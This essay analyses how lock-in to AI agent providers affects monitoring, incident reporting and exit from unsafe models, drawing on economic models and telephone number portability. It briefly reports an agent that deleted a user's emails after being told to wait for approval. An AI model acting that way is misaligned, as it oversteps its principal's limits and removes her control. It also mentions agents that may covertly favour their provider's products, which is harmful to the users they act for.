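# Interoperability and lock-in among AI agents, and their effect on safety oversight

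## What ties users to an AI agent, and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. Given a goal, an agent looks things up, fills in forms, sends messages and spends money until it finishes or somebody stops it, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits for the next question. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others have built agents into browsers and apps (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026). An agent's provider is the company that supplies the model, the software around it or both. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and answers for its use.

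Replacing one provider's AI agent with another's can take so much time and money that a deployer stays with its provider despite preferring a competitor. Economists call this lock-in, and it has long existed in telephone service, banking and software. With AI agents, a customer who switches also leaves behind logs, approval records and test results that anyone would need to judge whether the agent is safe. It is unsettled whether lock-in helps or hinders oversight, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

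### What a small firm would leave behind

A hypothetical joinery with twenty employees uses an AI agent for purchasing. Every morning the agent reads the stock sheet, compares suppliers' prices and drafts orders for timber, glue and fittings. It places orders of up to €2,000 itself and sends larger ones to the owner for approval. After eighteen months, the owner reads something worrying about the model and considers moving to another provider.

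The agent's owner has written several pages of instructions, called a prompt, and revised them whenever the model misread them. Many of those revisions address the quirks of one model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews about 20 agent projects and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems, reports that prompts, surrounding code and tests all came to depend on one model's behaviour. Even a newer model could therefore break a working agent, and some teams kept the old model running beside the new one.

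How much a prompt loses when it moves to another model is less clear. On programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 points from a model's own tuned prompt and 1.3 points from one tuned for another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a prompt borrowed from another model had an average effect of −1.4% on a language test. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models helped and 16 hurt. None of these tasks resembles buying timber, but the results suggest that the joinery could keep its prompt, lose some of the benefit of tuning, and recover it with a few days of rewriting.

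An agent's model runs inside a runtime, or harness, which is software that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and keeps its working state. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven runtimes for coding agents. They found that the makers of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, exploit features specific to their own models, which ties customers to those models. This may benefit customers less than the makers imply. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran the same 80 programming tasks in a vendor's runtime and in a neutral one. With Claude Opus 4.8, the vendor's runtime solved 48.8% and the neutral one 50.0%; with GPT-5.5, they solved 55.6% and 54.4%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error. The neutral runtime cost more per solved task, an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Claude and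 1.2 times with GPT-5.5, although missing usage records make the Claude comparison inconclusive.

A provider can also withdraw the runtime. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025) presented Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents. Eight months later, the company added a notice that the tool would close on November 30, 2026.

By now the joinery's agent has also stored which supplier delivers late, which foreman refuses substitutes and what oak cost last spring. This information is part of its memory, which is whatever an agent stores about a user or task and uses again in later sessions. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the think tank New America, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which an agent becomes harder to leave as it collects more context. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) makes a similar argument about consumers and adds that rights to move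 their data would weaken the effect. Neither work measures the effect.

Part of the cost of switching providers has been measured. Providers charge less for text that they have processed recently and still hold in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the price of continuing a conversation from one provider's cache with the price of sending the same history to a second provider for the first time. The second provider charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) and 26 times as much for 200,000. The extra charge falls mainly on the first request, and the second provider was 44 to 47% cheaper than the first would have been without its cache. The comparison covers only one pair of providers.

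Moving the memory at all may be the harder problem, even for a customer who stays with the same company. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants interface, which many developers had used to build agents. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* said the company would provide no automated tool for moving stored conversations to the replacement, and offered a sample script instead. The guide also advised developers to turn old assistants into reusable prompts stored with OpenAI, then warned that these were being phased out too. In its schedule of closures, OpenAI now tells customers to keep prompts in their own code.

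The joinery can rebuild the agent's connections to the stock sheet, the accounting package and the suppliers' ordering systems more easily if the new agent supports the same protocol, a published set of message formats and rules that programs use to communicate. It would still have to issue new credentials and decide again what the new agent may do with them.

Past approvals may be the most dangerous thing to copy between agents, though they look like the simplest. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compared the documentation of several agent products and found that "approved" means different things in them. In DeepSeek's runtime, an approval covers one tool call. In Codex, it can cover a whole category of commands for a session. Amazon's AgentCore records a policy engine's decision, which doesn't require any person's consent. If a migration script copied a bare "approved" flag from a product that approves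 single calls to one that approves whole categories, permission for one load of oak could become permission for every order that day. A large company may avoid this by keeping its own host, a system that decides which agent actions may happen and records them. The joinery has no host, so its approvals exist only inside the provider's product.

An agent's logs also tie users to it. Suppose the agent sent an order just before the user switched agents, and the connection failed before the supplier replied. The order may have gone through, and a new agent without a record of the attempt could easily place it again. Majid notes that even a timestamped log of the call does not establish whether the supplier acted on it.

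The owner may also have a test suite, perhaps forty old purchasing decisions with the right answer beside each. But three quarters of the projects that Pan and colleagues examined had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback and side-by-side trials. Deployers who built their tests in OpenAI's Evals product faced the same closing date as users of Agent Builder. The owner would need those tests to find out whether the replacement is any safer.

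### Lock-in, portability and interoperability

Everything in that inventory adds to the joinery's switching cost, which is whatever a customer loses or spends in changing provider, including data, retraining, rebuilding and, in some trades, recertification. Larger organisations also have trouble switching. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a finding by the European Central Bank's supervisors that, at the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced externally were difficult or impossible to substitute. The figure covers all kinds of outsourcing, so it indicates how common the problem is in general but doesn't measure it for AI agents.

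Much of this lock-in may disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will handle migration themselves, mapping one database to another and testing the connections. Lasting lock-in would then come only from context that a customer cannot export and counterparties who refuse to move. There is already some evidence for this. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex includes an importer that converts a user's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to translate the settings. But the importer reads files on the user's own disk. If the joinery's memory, approvals and logs are on a provider's servers, an agent cannot retrieve them without an export function. On this view, the joinery's records would be harder to move than its prompts, runtime and connections.

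Portability is the ability to take data, memory or settings from one provider to another in usable form. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different companies to work together. The joinery could have either without the other. For example, its agent might connect to every supplier's systems even if the agent's memory could not be moved to another provider.

Vertical interoperability lets an agent work with the platform it acts on, such as an operating system, a web shop or a supplier's ordering system. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, supports this. Horizontal interoperability lets agents work with each other, as when a joinery's purchasing agent negotiates with a timber merchant's sales agent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol supports this kind. Adversarial interoperability is interoperability that one side has not agreed to. For example, the joinery's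 agent might log in to the merchant's website with the joinery owner's password and click through the pages as an employee would, although the merchant has forbidden automated buyers.

Whether a platform consents to admitting agents affects oversight as well as competition. A platform that has agreed can issue agents credentials and record their actions separately, while one that hasn't may be unable to tell an agent from a person. Writing about virtual worlds in *Varieties of Interoperability in the Metaverse*, Aguerre and Maquieira Alonzo (2026) describe an ongoing dispute between people who favour adversarial access as a way to break lock-in and people who warn that forced openness would weaken security. They add that openness sometimes helps security too, for instance when trusted parties need to coordinate.

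### Monitoring, reporting and leaving

Monitoring means following what an agent does closely enough to recognise a bad action and interrupt it. For example, the joinery's owner would want to see that the agent had changed a delivery address after she approved the order. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody can specify its triggers beforehand, and that undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. The joinery's order can't be undone once the merchant has cut the timber to size.

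The same article shows how the European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee and halt it. The deployer must monitor the system and suspend it when risks appear, but has no clear duty to carry out the supplier's oversight measures. The supplier often builds on another company's model and is unlikely to receive enough information about that model to do its job well. Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and an agent that buys timber would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

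An incident report notifies an authority, a provider or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta whose agent, running on the open-source framework OpenClaw, deleted emails after she had told it to recommend deletions and wait. She could report this because she knew what she had asked for and could see what happened. In the joinery's case, the facts would be split among three parties. The owner knows that two lorries arrived, the merchant has the orders, and the provider has the record of the session in which the agent decided to order twice. A useful report has to combine these facts, which is why Genasci Smith and colleagues want authorities to be able to identify agents, trace their actions across platforms and assign liability.

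To leave an unsafe model, a customer has to stop using it and continue the work another way, soon enough to limit the harm. An older version from the same provider is sometimes enough, but the customer may need a different provider. In either case, the customer needs a reason to believe the model is unsafe, a tested replacement, and a list of actions still in progress.

Anyone replacing an agent's model also has to decide how much of the old model's history to bring. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model handle the early part of a series of shopping or travel tasks, then gave its full history to a second model. The second model tended to take on the first one's habits. In the shopping tasks, once Qwen3.5-27B had inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned budgets and verification about as rarely as the smaller model did. Summarising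 the history first weakened the effect and raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score with its own history. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a related loss when models are switched mid-task. A stronger model that took over a weaker one's unfinished work recovered 47% of the quality gap in a Claude pair and 36% in a GPT pair. These experiments concern competence and don't show whether deceptive or reckless behaviour carries over in the same way. The possibility is still a reason to give the new model a summary and keep the full transcripts for investigators.

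No single party is well placed for all of this work.

| Who | Monitoring | Incident reporting | Stopping or leaving | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Follows its model across customers, and whole sessions if it also operates the runtime | Can report faults in the model | Corrects or withdraws the model for everyone | What the deployer intended, and what happened after the action |
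| Deployer | Compares actions with its own rules and orders | Often notices harm first | Revokes credentials; changes model or provider | Full logs, known faults of the model, exportable memory |
| Platform | Sees requests to its own service | Can report suspicious requests | Blocks the agent from its service | An agent identifier: a label that tells others which agent is acting and, where possible, for whom |
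| Regulator | Mostly inspects afterwards | Receives reports and connects similar ones | Orders a company to act | Reports that name the model version, runtime and deployer |
| Outside evaluator | Tests the agent before or during its release | Publishes what the tests reveal | Can only advise | Access to the system as customers use it, and freedom to publish |

### The case for closure and the case for openness

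One hypothesis is that a closed system is easier to oversee. A single company trains the model, operates the runtime and stores the memory and logs, so it is clear whom to hold responsible. The company can compare the joinery's odd order with its other customers' sessions, correct the fault for all of them, and cut the agent off if necessary. An argument by Gardhouse and colleagues gives this some support. They say that certain safeguards, such as preventing a model from producing prohibited content, work more reliably in the model than in each product built on it. Open systems have also been released with too little care. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol without a built-in way of checking authorisation, and later versions still leave it optional. OpenClaw spread quickly although, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, its design included no safety or security guardrails.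 On its own, a joinery with twenty employees is also unlikely to detect a subtle fault in a model.

The opposing hypothesis starts from the accountable company's own interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys from other shops on a customer's behalf. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. If the joinery's provider took a commission from one timber merchant, the people best placed to notice would be the provider's own employees. In an open system, the owner could read the logs or run her forty test cases on a competitor's agent, or hire someone to do so. Outside evaluators could check the provider's assurances. Customers would leave if they found a model unsafe, and a provider that expected this would have a reason to fix the model first.

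That argument assumes that customers will look at the information available to them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners named technical performance and reliability as their top priority in building agents, and 3% named governance. The argument for closure has a similar weakness, since a provider with a complete view may still hesitate to withdraw a profitable model. Oversight therefore depends a good deal on how companies and customers act once they have the information, which the system's design does not determine.

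A system can also be open in some parts and closed in others. The joinery could rent a closed model but keep the approvals, logs and tests on its own machines. A provider could publish its connection protocol but refuse to export memory. Closing the model lets one company correct a fault for everyone, but that is no obvious reason to close the logs.

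## A model of why locked-in customers monitor less

Advocates of openness expect a provider to fix faults because customers who find one may leave. A locked-in customer doesn't put that pressure on the provider, and she also has less reason to look for faults.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the joinery's owner could pay a bookkeeper to compare the agent's orders with the stock sheet and the invoices. The checks cost c and find a serious fault with probability p. The fault would cost her L if she kept the agent, while leaving would cost her s, the switching cost. If s is below L, she leaves on finding the fault and saves the difference. If s is above L, she stays, and the discovery gains her nothing. Monitoring is therefore worth

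p × max(L − s, 0) − c

Let L = 100, p = 0.3 and c = 10, in hundreds of euros. At s = 60, finding the fault saves her 40, so the checks are worth 12 on average, 2 more than they cost. At s = 70, they are worth 9 and cost 10, so she stops paying for them. The break-even point is s = L − c/p, or about 67.

At s = 70 she would still leave if she had proof of the fault, because staying costs 100. In this example, then, when s is between 67 and 100, lock-in stops her from checking for the fault, but she would still leave if she learned of it. Evidence from other people, such as a published incident report, would be especially useful to her in that range.

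### The provider's response

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, also model the provider's decisions. Their model has a provider, a deployer and a regulator that follows fixed rules. The provider moves first, choosing auditability t (how easily others can examine the system) and mitigation e (its work to prevent harm). The deployer sees both, adopts the system if t reaches a minimum set by procurement or certification rules, and then chooses how much to monitor, m. If harm then occurs and there is usable evidence of it, the regulator penalises the provider and the deployer recovers part of its loss.

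The probability of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk without any mitigation. The probability of usable evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), so auditability and monitoring both raise it, with diminishing returns. The payoffs are:

Provider: B − k_t t²/2 − k_e e²/2 − λF(θ − e)(p + Δ)

Deployer: V − I − k_m m²/2 − κ(θ − e)(1 − δp/(1 + s))

B is what the provider gains from adoption, and λF is the size of the penalty. Δ is the additional exposure from independent auditors, who need neither the provider's permission nor the deployer's monitoring. V is the system's value to the deployer, I is the cost of integrating it, and κ is the deployer's loss if harm occurs. The three k terms set how quickly the costs of auditability, mitigation and monitoring grow.

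The switching cost enters through the last bracket. With evidence in hand, a deployer that was free to leave would recover a share δ of its loss. Burnat and Davidson divide that share by 1 + s, so s = 1 halves the recovery and s = 9 cuts it to a tenth. (Here s is a pure number, not a sum of money.) The deployer monitors until a little more monitoring would cost as much as it recovers:

k_m m = κ(θ − e) β(1 − p) δ/(1 + s)

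A higher s shrinks the right-hand side, so the deployer monitors less and less evidence reaches the regulator. The provider then faces a smaller expected penalty, and chooses its mitigation accordingly:

e = (λF/k_e) [p + (1 − p)βm/(1 + βm) + Δ]

The first term in the bracket is the risk that evidence emerges. The middle term arises because a deployer monitors a safer system less, as there is less to find, and the provider also benefits from this reduced monitoring. Both terms shrink as monitoring falls.

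The provider never raises auditability above the required minimum, because doing so costs money and helps the regulator. Its documentation would look the same at s = 1 and s = 9. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the provider meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

Their worked example sets θ at 0.6, the minimum auditability at 0.2 and the remaining constants at 1. The row for s = 0 below isn't in their paper but follows from the same equations.

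| Switching cost s | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Reducing s from 9 to 1 lowers the probability of harm by about 27%, although the probability of evidence rises only from 0.21 to 0.26. Nearly half of the extra mitigation comes from the middle term, which represents the provider's wish to give its customer less reason to monitor.

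Even free switching leaves a 21% chance of harm. Harm disappears in the last row, which combines portability with independent audits, but portability contributes nothing to that result. Under Burnat and Davidson's formula, an audit exposure of 0.42 would eliminate harm in this example at any switching cost. They also prove more generally that, for every level of lock-in, some finite amount of independent auditing raises mitigation to the social optimum. Incident reporting and liability for actual harm also raise mitigation without relying on the deployer's ability to leave. All of this assumes that the auditors are independent and that reports reach the regulator in usable form. An audit whose scope the provider negotiates would add little to Δ.

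### What the authors assume

Burnat and Davidson assume, rather than derive, that switching costs weaken recourse. The deployer in their model never leaves its provider. It recovers less money as the switching cost s rises because their formula divides by 1 + s. That's plausible for a negotiated refund, since a provider will concede more to a customer who might leave, but another formula would give a stronger or weaker effect. The model also has only one provider and one round of play, and they describe its numbers as illustrative.

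The prediction that locked-in deployers monitor less also assumes that their exposure stays the same. In the monitoring equation, κ and s appear only as the ratio κ/(1 + s), so a deployer with s = 9 and five times the exposure monitors exactly as much as one with s = 1. Deep integration probably raises both κ and s. A bank that runs its payments through an agent may be far more locked in than the joinery and still watch the agent more closely, because it has more to lose.

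The model also assumes that the deployer will adopt any system that meets the minimum auditability, so a careless provider loses no sales. Economists who study switching costs have paid much more attention to this stage, before the sale. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that a seller gains market power over a buyer once she has made her first purchase, and sellers compete beforehand to acquire that power. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, analysed a market with two firms and two periods, in which prices start low and rise once customers are partly locked in. Perhaps AI providers would compete for new customers on safety as well as on discounts.

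Farrell and Klemperer doubt that such early competition usually makes up for later lock-in, and they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* challenges that view with a model calibrated on packaged goods, where lock-in is imperfect. Neither work is about safety. Safety seems harder to compete on in advance, because a buyer can compare discounts when she signs but will find it difficult to specify and check a promise to keep fixing faults for three years.

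### Complaining, suing and restricting the agent

A customer who stays can still try to get a fault fixed. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving an organisation, from voice, trying to change it by complaint or protest. If complaints alone got faults fixed, recourse would no longer depend on s, and the central assumption of Burnat and Davidson's model would fail.

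Hirschman thought that the possibility of exit makes people less willing to complain but makes their complaints more effective. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model of this in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*. A firm compensates a customer who complains if her future business is worth more than the compensation. Under perfect competition, her business is worth too little to justify compensating her. Under pure monopoly, the firm knows she'll come back, so her threat to leave isn't credible. Complaints work best between these extremes, where a few firms earn good margins. Their evidence comes from about 3.9 million tweets to or about seven US airlines. Complaints rose when flights ran late, particularly where the airline dominated the airport, and airlines were more likely to answer customers from those places.

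That result is somewhat encouraging for customers of the few large AI providers. But customers in the main model can change firms at almost no cost, so it shows the effect of having few competitors rather than the effect of lock-in. The joinery might have five providers to choose from and still have eighteen months of records stuck with one. Its switching cost makes the owner more profitable to keep but also less likely to leave, and we can't tell from the airline data which effect is larger.

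Easy exit may even reduce the number of warnings. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, studied complaints about US local telephone service and found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture. Gans and colleagues summarise the finding as fewer complaints to the federal regulator in more competitive markets. An AI customer who can leave easily might do so without telling anyone why, which would protect her but not warn other customers.

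*Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) found that across 316 Reddit communities, negative comments about moderators were associated with changes in rules or moderators, while members' departures had little or no such association. The data are correlational, and volunteer moderators lose no revenue when a member leaves, so the finding is weak evidence about paying customers.

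A closer case is the protest over GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT for most users when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. Some users had built work routines around GPT-4o's quirks, and others had become attached to it. OpenAI restored the model within days, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The protest gave users about six more months with the model. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, so the protesters were defending a model that the company considered worse in one respect relevant to safety. Customers can therefore push a provider to keep a risky model as well as to fix one.

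A lawsuit depends less on a customer's bargaining position, because a court can award damages to a customer who doesn't intend to leave. It does require evidence. Burnat and Davidson note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software but still requires the claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. To prove these, the joinery's owner would need session records that her provider holds.

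The model has so far assumed that finding a fault helps the customer only if she then leaves or claims money. She could also keep the agent and restrict it, for example by approving every order herself. Suppose restriction costs r and prevents the whole loss. Monitoring is then worth p × max(L − min(s, r), 0) − c. With r = 40 and the earlier numbers, monitoring is worth 8 both at s = 70 and when leaving is impossible.

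This seems to me​​ the most serious objection to the claim that locked-in customers stop monitoring.

Restricting the agent does less to restore the provider's incentives, because the owner keeps paying for it and the provider feels no pressure unless the owner also reports the fault. Restriction also doesn't help when harm occurs before anyone can step in, or when the deployer has no controls of its own.

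*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models deployers that can reduce risk without leaving their provider. Several competing firms build on one provider's model, bear the cost of its accidents and can pay for extra safety training themselves. Competition generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider also has some reason to invest, since a safer model earns higher fees, but the fees don't capture the full benefit, so it may still invest too little. Burnat and Davidson, by contrast, hold the provider's revenue constant. Tsoy considers routine errors such as unqualified advice and leaves out catastrophic risks.

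### When buyers cannot see safety

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the deployer observes how much mitigation the provider has done. Real buyers often can't observe this, and when they can't, easier switching could make matters worse, because providers would compete on what buyers can see.

English hospitals offer a comparison. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, studied the 1990s, when hospitals competed mainly on price and there was little information about quality. Competition shortened waiting times, but it was also associated with more deaths from heart attacks. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) examined later reforms that gave patients more choice while prices stayed fixed. After 2006, heart-attack mortality fell faster in the more competitive areas. Fixed prices don't seem to explain the whole difference, because competition can evidently improve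 one treatment and worsen another under similar rules. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after restrictions on choice were relaxed, hospitals with more rivals reduced quality for hip and knee replacements. They think regulated prices were the likely reason.

Buyers who can switch AI models seem to care most about capability. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports that demand responds only weakly to price and that quality and capability often outweigh cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Lower switching costs would presumably make that loss larger and faster. Portability is therefore more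 likely to improve safety if buyers can also compare published safety results.

### Estimating the switching cost

How much this matters depends on s, which is hard to infer from how often customers switch. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider within a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. A low switching rate doesn't prove that s is high, because satisfied customers stay too.

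Large changes in market share don't prove that it's low either. The same paper reports that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Farrell and Shapiro (1988), in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, showed that this can happen in a market with lock-in because the established firm concentrates on its existing customers and concedes new ones to its rival. Enterprises also often add a second provider without dropping the first.

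Prices give rough bounds on s. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) interprets the premium that customers pay for American models as partly what they pay to avoid migrating. But they also pay it for reliability, so the premium overstates s. According to the paper, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, so its expected savings must have exceeded the cost of moving.

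OpenRouter's records are detailed, but they cover an unusual group of buyers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as developers who want the option to switch, and predicts that companies with validated integrations will migrate more slowly. An estimate of s from OpenRouter's records would therefore probably be too low for a bank. In any case, token charges may be a small part of s, with staff time, retesting and lost records making up most of it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* compared two providers and found no switching cost left in the price after allowing for their different rates.

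The switching cost could be better estimated from how far one provider's price has to rise, or its quality fall, before similar deployers leave. Invoices and staff hours from completed migrations would measure it more directly, but companies that switch voluntarily tend to be those that can do so cheaply. Forced changes, such as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, avoid that bias.

Testing whether lock-in reduces monitoring would also require data on monitoring. Burnat and Davidson suggest measuring how often deployers run evaluations and how much they spend on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). A researcher could compare these figures for deployers with similar exposure to harm, before and after a rule makes records exportable.

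## Telephone networks: keeping a number and tracing a fraudulent call

A US business that changed telephone company once had to give up the number printed on its letterheads, vans and advertisements. Regulators made toll-free numbers portable in 1993 and mobile numbers in 2003, and economists compared the markets before and after. US law also requires carriers to connect with newcomers, some of which have used the connection to pass on fraudulent calls.

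### How a number moves

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. Its section on *Interconnection*, in the U.S. Code (2011), requires every carrier to connect with other carriers' networks, directly or indirectly. Without this duty, a new company's customers might have been able to call only each other. Local carriers must also let competitors resell their service and offer number portability "to the extent technically feasible". Cooley's *FCC Proposal Intended to Speed the Industry Transition to IP Interconnection* (2025) describes heavier duties for the established local companies, which must accept a connection at any technically feasible point and let competitors install equipment in their switching buildings.

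The duty to connect creates interoperability. Portability comes from the duty to release numbers, and it required a new way of routing calls. Each block of numbers used to belong to one carrier's switch, the equipment that connects calls, so carriers could route a call from its digits alone. Once customers could take their numbers elsewhere, carriers needed a shared database to route calls.

Suppose the joinery were in Ohio and its owner changed telephone company. The new carrier would ask the old one to confirm the account details, then list the joinery's number in the database with a routing number for its own switch. When a timber merchant dialled the same number as before, a carrier along the route would look it up, find the routing number and send the call to the new switch.

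The owner would deal only with her new carrier. The old carrier couldn't refuse the transfer, even if she owed it money. It would also have to act quickly, because in 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, cut the deadline for simple transfers from four business days to one.

### What portability did to prices and market shares

Before May 1993, the three digits after 800 in a toll-free number identified the long-distance company that carried the call. Viard (2007), in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied what happened when customers could keep these numbers after changing companies. He used 219 contracts between AT&T and large businesses from 1990 to 1994, comparing those that included toll-free service with a control group that covered only services that had always been portable.

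Prices fell by 7.8% on the contracts with toll-free service and didn't change significantly on the others. Somewhat less than half of the fall came after the regulator announced portability but before it took effect. Toll-free calls were only part of each contract, and Viard estimates that the price of those calls fell by about 14%. Prices for the separate toll-free services of AT&T and its competitor MCI fell by about the same percentage.

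The FCC required carriers to charge old and new customers the same price, so a carrier that wanted to win new customers with a discount had to offer it to everyone. AI providers negotiate privately with large customers and may respond differently.

Toll-free customers were not completely locked in before 1993 either. Viard traced the numbers of large mail-order firms and found that many MCI and Sprint customers had already left AT&T, even though they had to change numbers. His sample was small, and he had no comprehensive data on switching after numbers became portable.

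*Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) examined the introduction of mobile number portability in November 2003. It combined prices of individual phone plans, a survey of about 60,000 households and quality ratings from *Consumer Reports*, covering January 2003 to June 2004. Average access fees fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract, and carriers with larger market shares cut prices more.

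The changes in market share are more direct evidence of whether customers leave a bad provider. Verizon had the best quality ratings and AT&T the worst. They cut prices by almost the same amount, 5.6% and 5.7%, but Verizon's average share rose by 1.3 percentage points while AT&T's fell by 4.2 points, about a fifth of its previous share. Many customers seem to have tolerated poor service to keep their numbers. The evidence is weaker than Viard's in one respect, because all the major markets adopted portability together, leaving no unaffected market for comparison. Mobile customers could also hear a bad line and read the ratings, while buyers of AI agents have no equally easy way to recognise an unsafe model.

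The technology for toll-free portability was available in 1987, but the court overseeing AT&T's break-up had ruled that it belonged to AT&T. Viard concludes that this delayed portability, and the lower prices, by six years. That is evidence about the effect of a late rule, but neither study measures how much a slow transfer of an individual number deters customers. A business would presumably be more reluctant to switch if it expected to miss a week of calls rather than an hour, which is why there is a deadline for transfers.

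### Calls with false numbers

A telephone call carries the caller's number, but for a long time the receiving carrier had no reliable way to check that it was genuine. A fraudster could display a bank's number if any connected carrier was willing to pass on the call. Displaying a different number, known as spoofing, is sometimes legitimate, as when a company wants every outgoing call to show its main line.

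The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that some carriers cooperate with fraudsters or don't ask questions because they earn money from traffic, while checking its source costs money and may lose them a customer. The document cites an analysis by the telecoms company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the unlawful calls it examined and 45 for 90%. The FCC's database listed 10,872 carriers at the time. So a few companies cause most of the harm, and investigators can often identify them. The document also describes how other companies went on accepting scam calls from one carrier, SK Teleco, after repeated investigations had pointed to it.

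### Signing a call

Congress responded in 2019 with a law requiring carriers to authenticate callers' numbers on their internet-based networks. Carriers do this by signing calls under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

A carrier obtains a token showing that it may take part in the scheme, then exchanges the token for a digital certificate. Certificates expire, so a carrier has to keep proving it is still authorised. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides who qualifies and can revoke the token. STI-GA (2026) reports that many carriers left the scheme and many joined in 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders.

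When a customer makes a call, her carrier assesses what it knows about her and her right to use the number. It puts this assessment, called an attestation, into a short message with the caller's number and the carrier's identity, signs the message cryptographically and sends it with the call. The receiving carrier uses a public key to check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the message. It can then use the attestation to help decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as suspicious.

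Attestation has three levels. The last two columns below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on calls received by hundreds of carriers that use the company's software.

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified her right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
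| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified her right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call arrived from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can properly receive an A attestation, because it covers only the caller's right to use the number.

Carriers also award an A without doing the checks. Lingo Telecom relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers when it gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Sometimes the signing carrier doesn't know the caller, because a reseller stands between them or the customer obtained the number from another company. The FCC has proposed rules on what a carrier must verify in these cases before it awards an A.

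### Tracing a call and removing a carrier

If a fraudulent call gets through, the Industry Traceback Group, a private body under FCC supervision, tries to find where it came from. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which company handed it over, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the carrier that first accepted the call. A signature can shorten the search by identifying the carrier that signed the call. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that carriers must answer within 24 hours, and that in November 2026 the FCC banned eight carriers that had ignored several requests.

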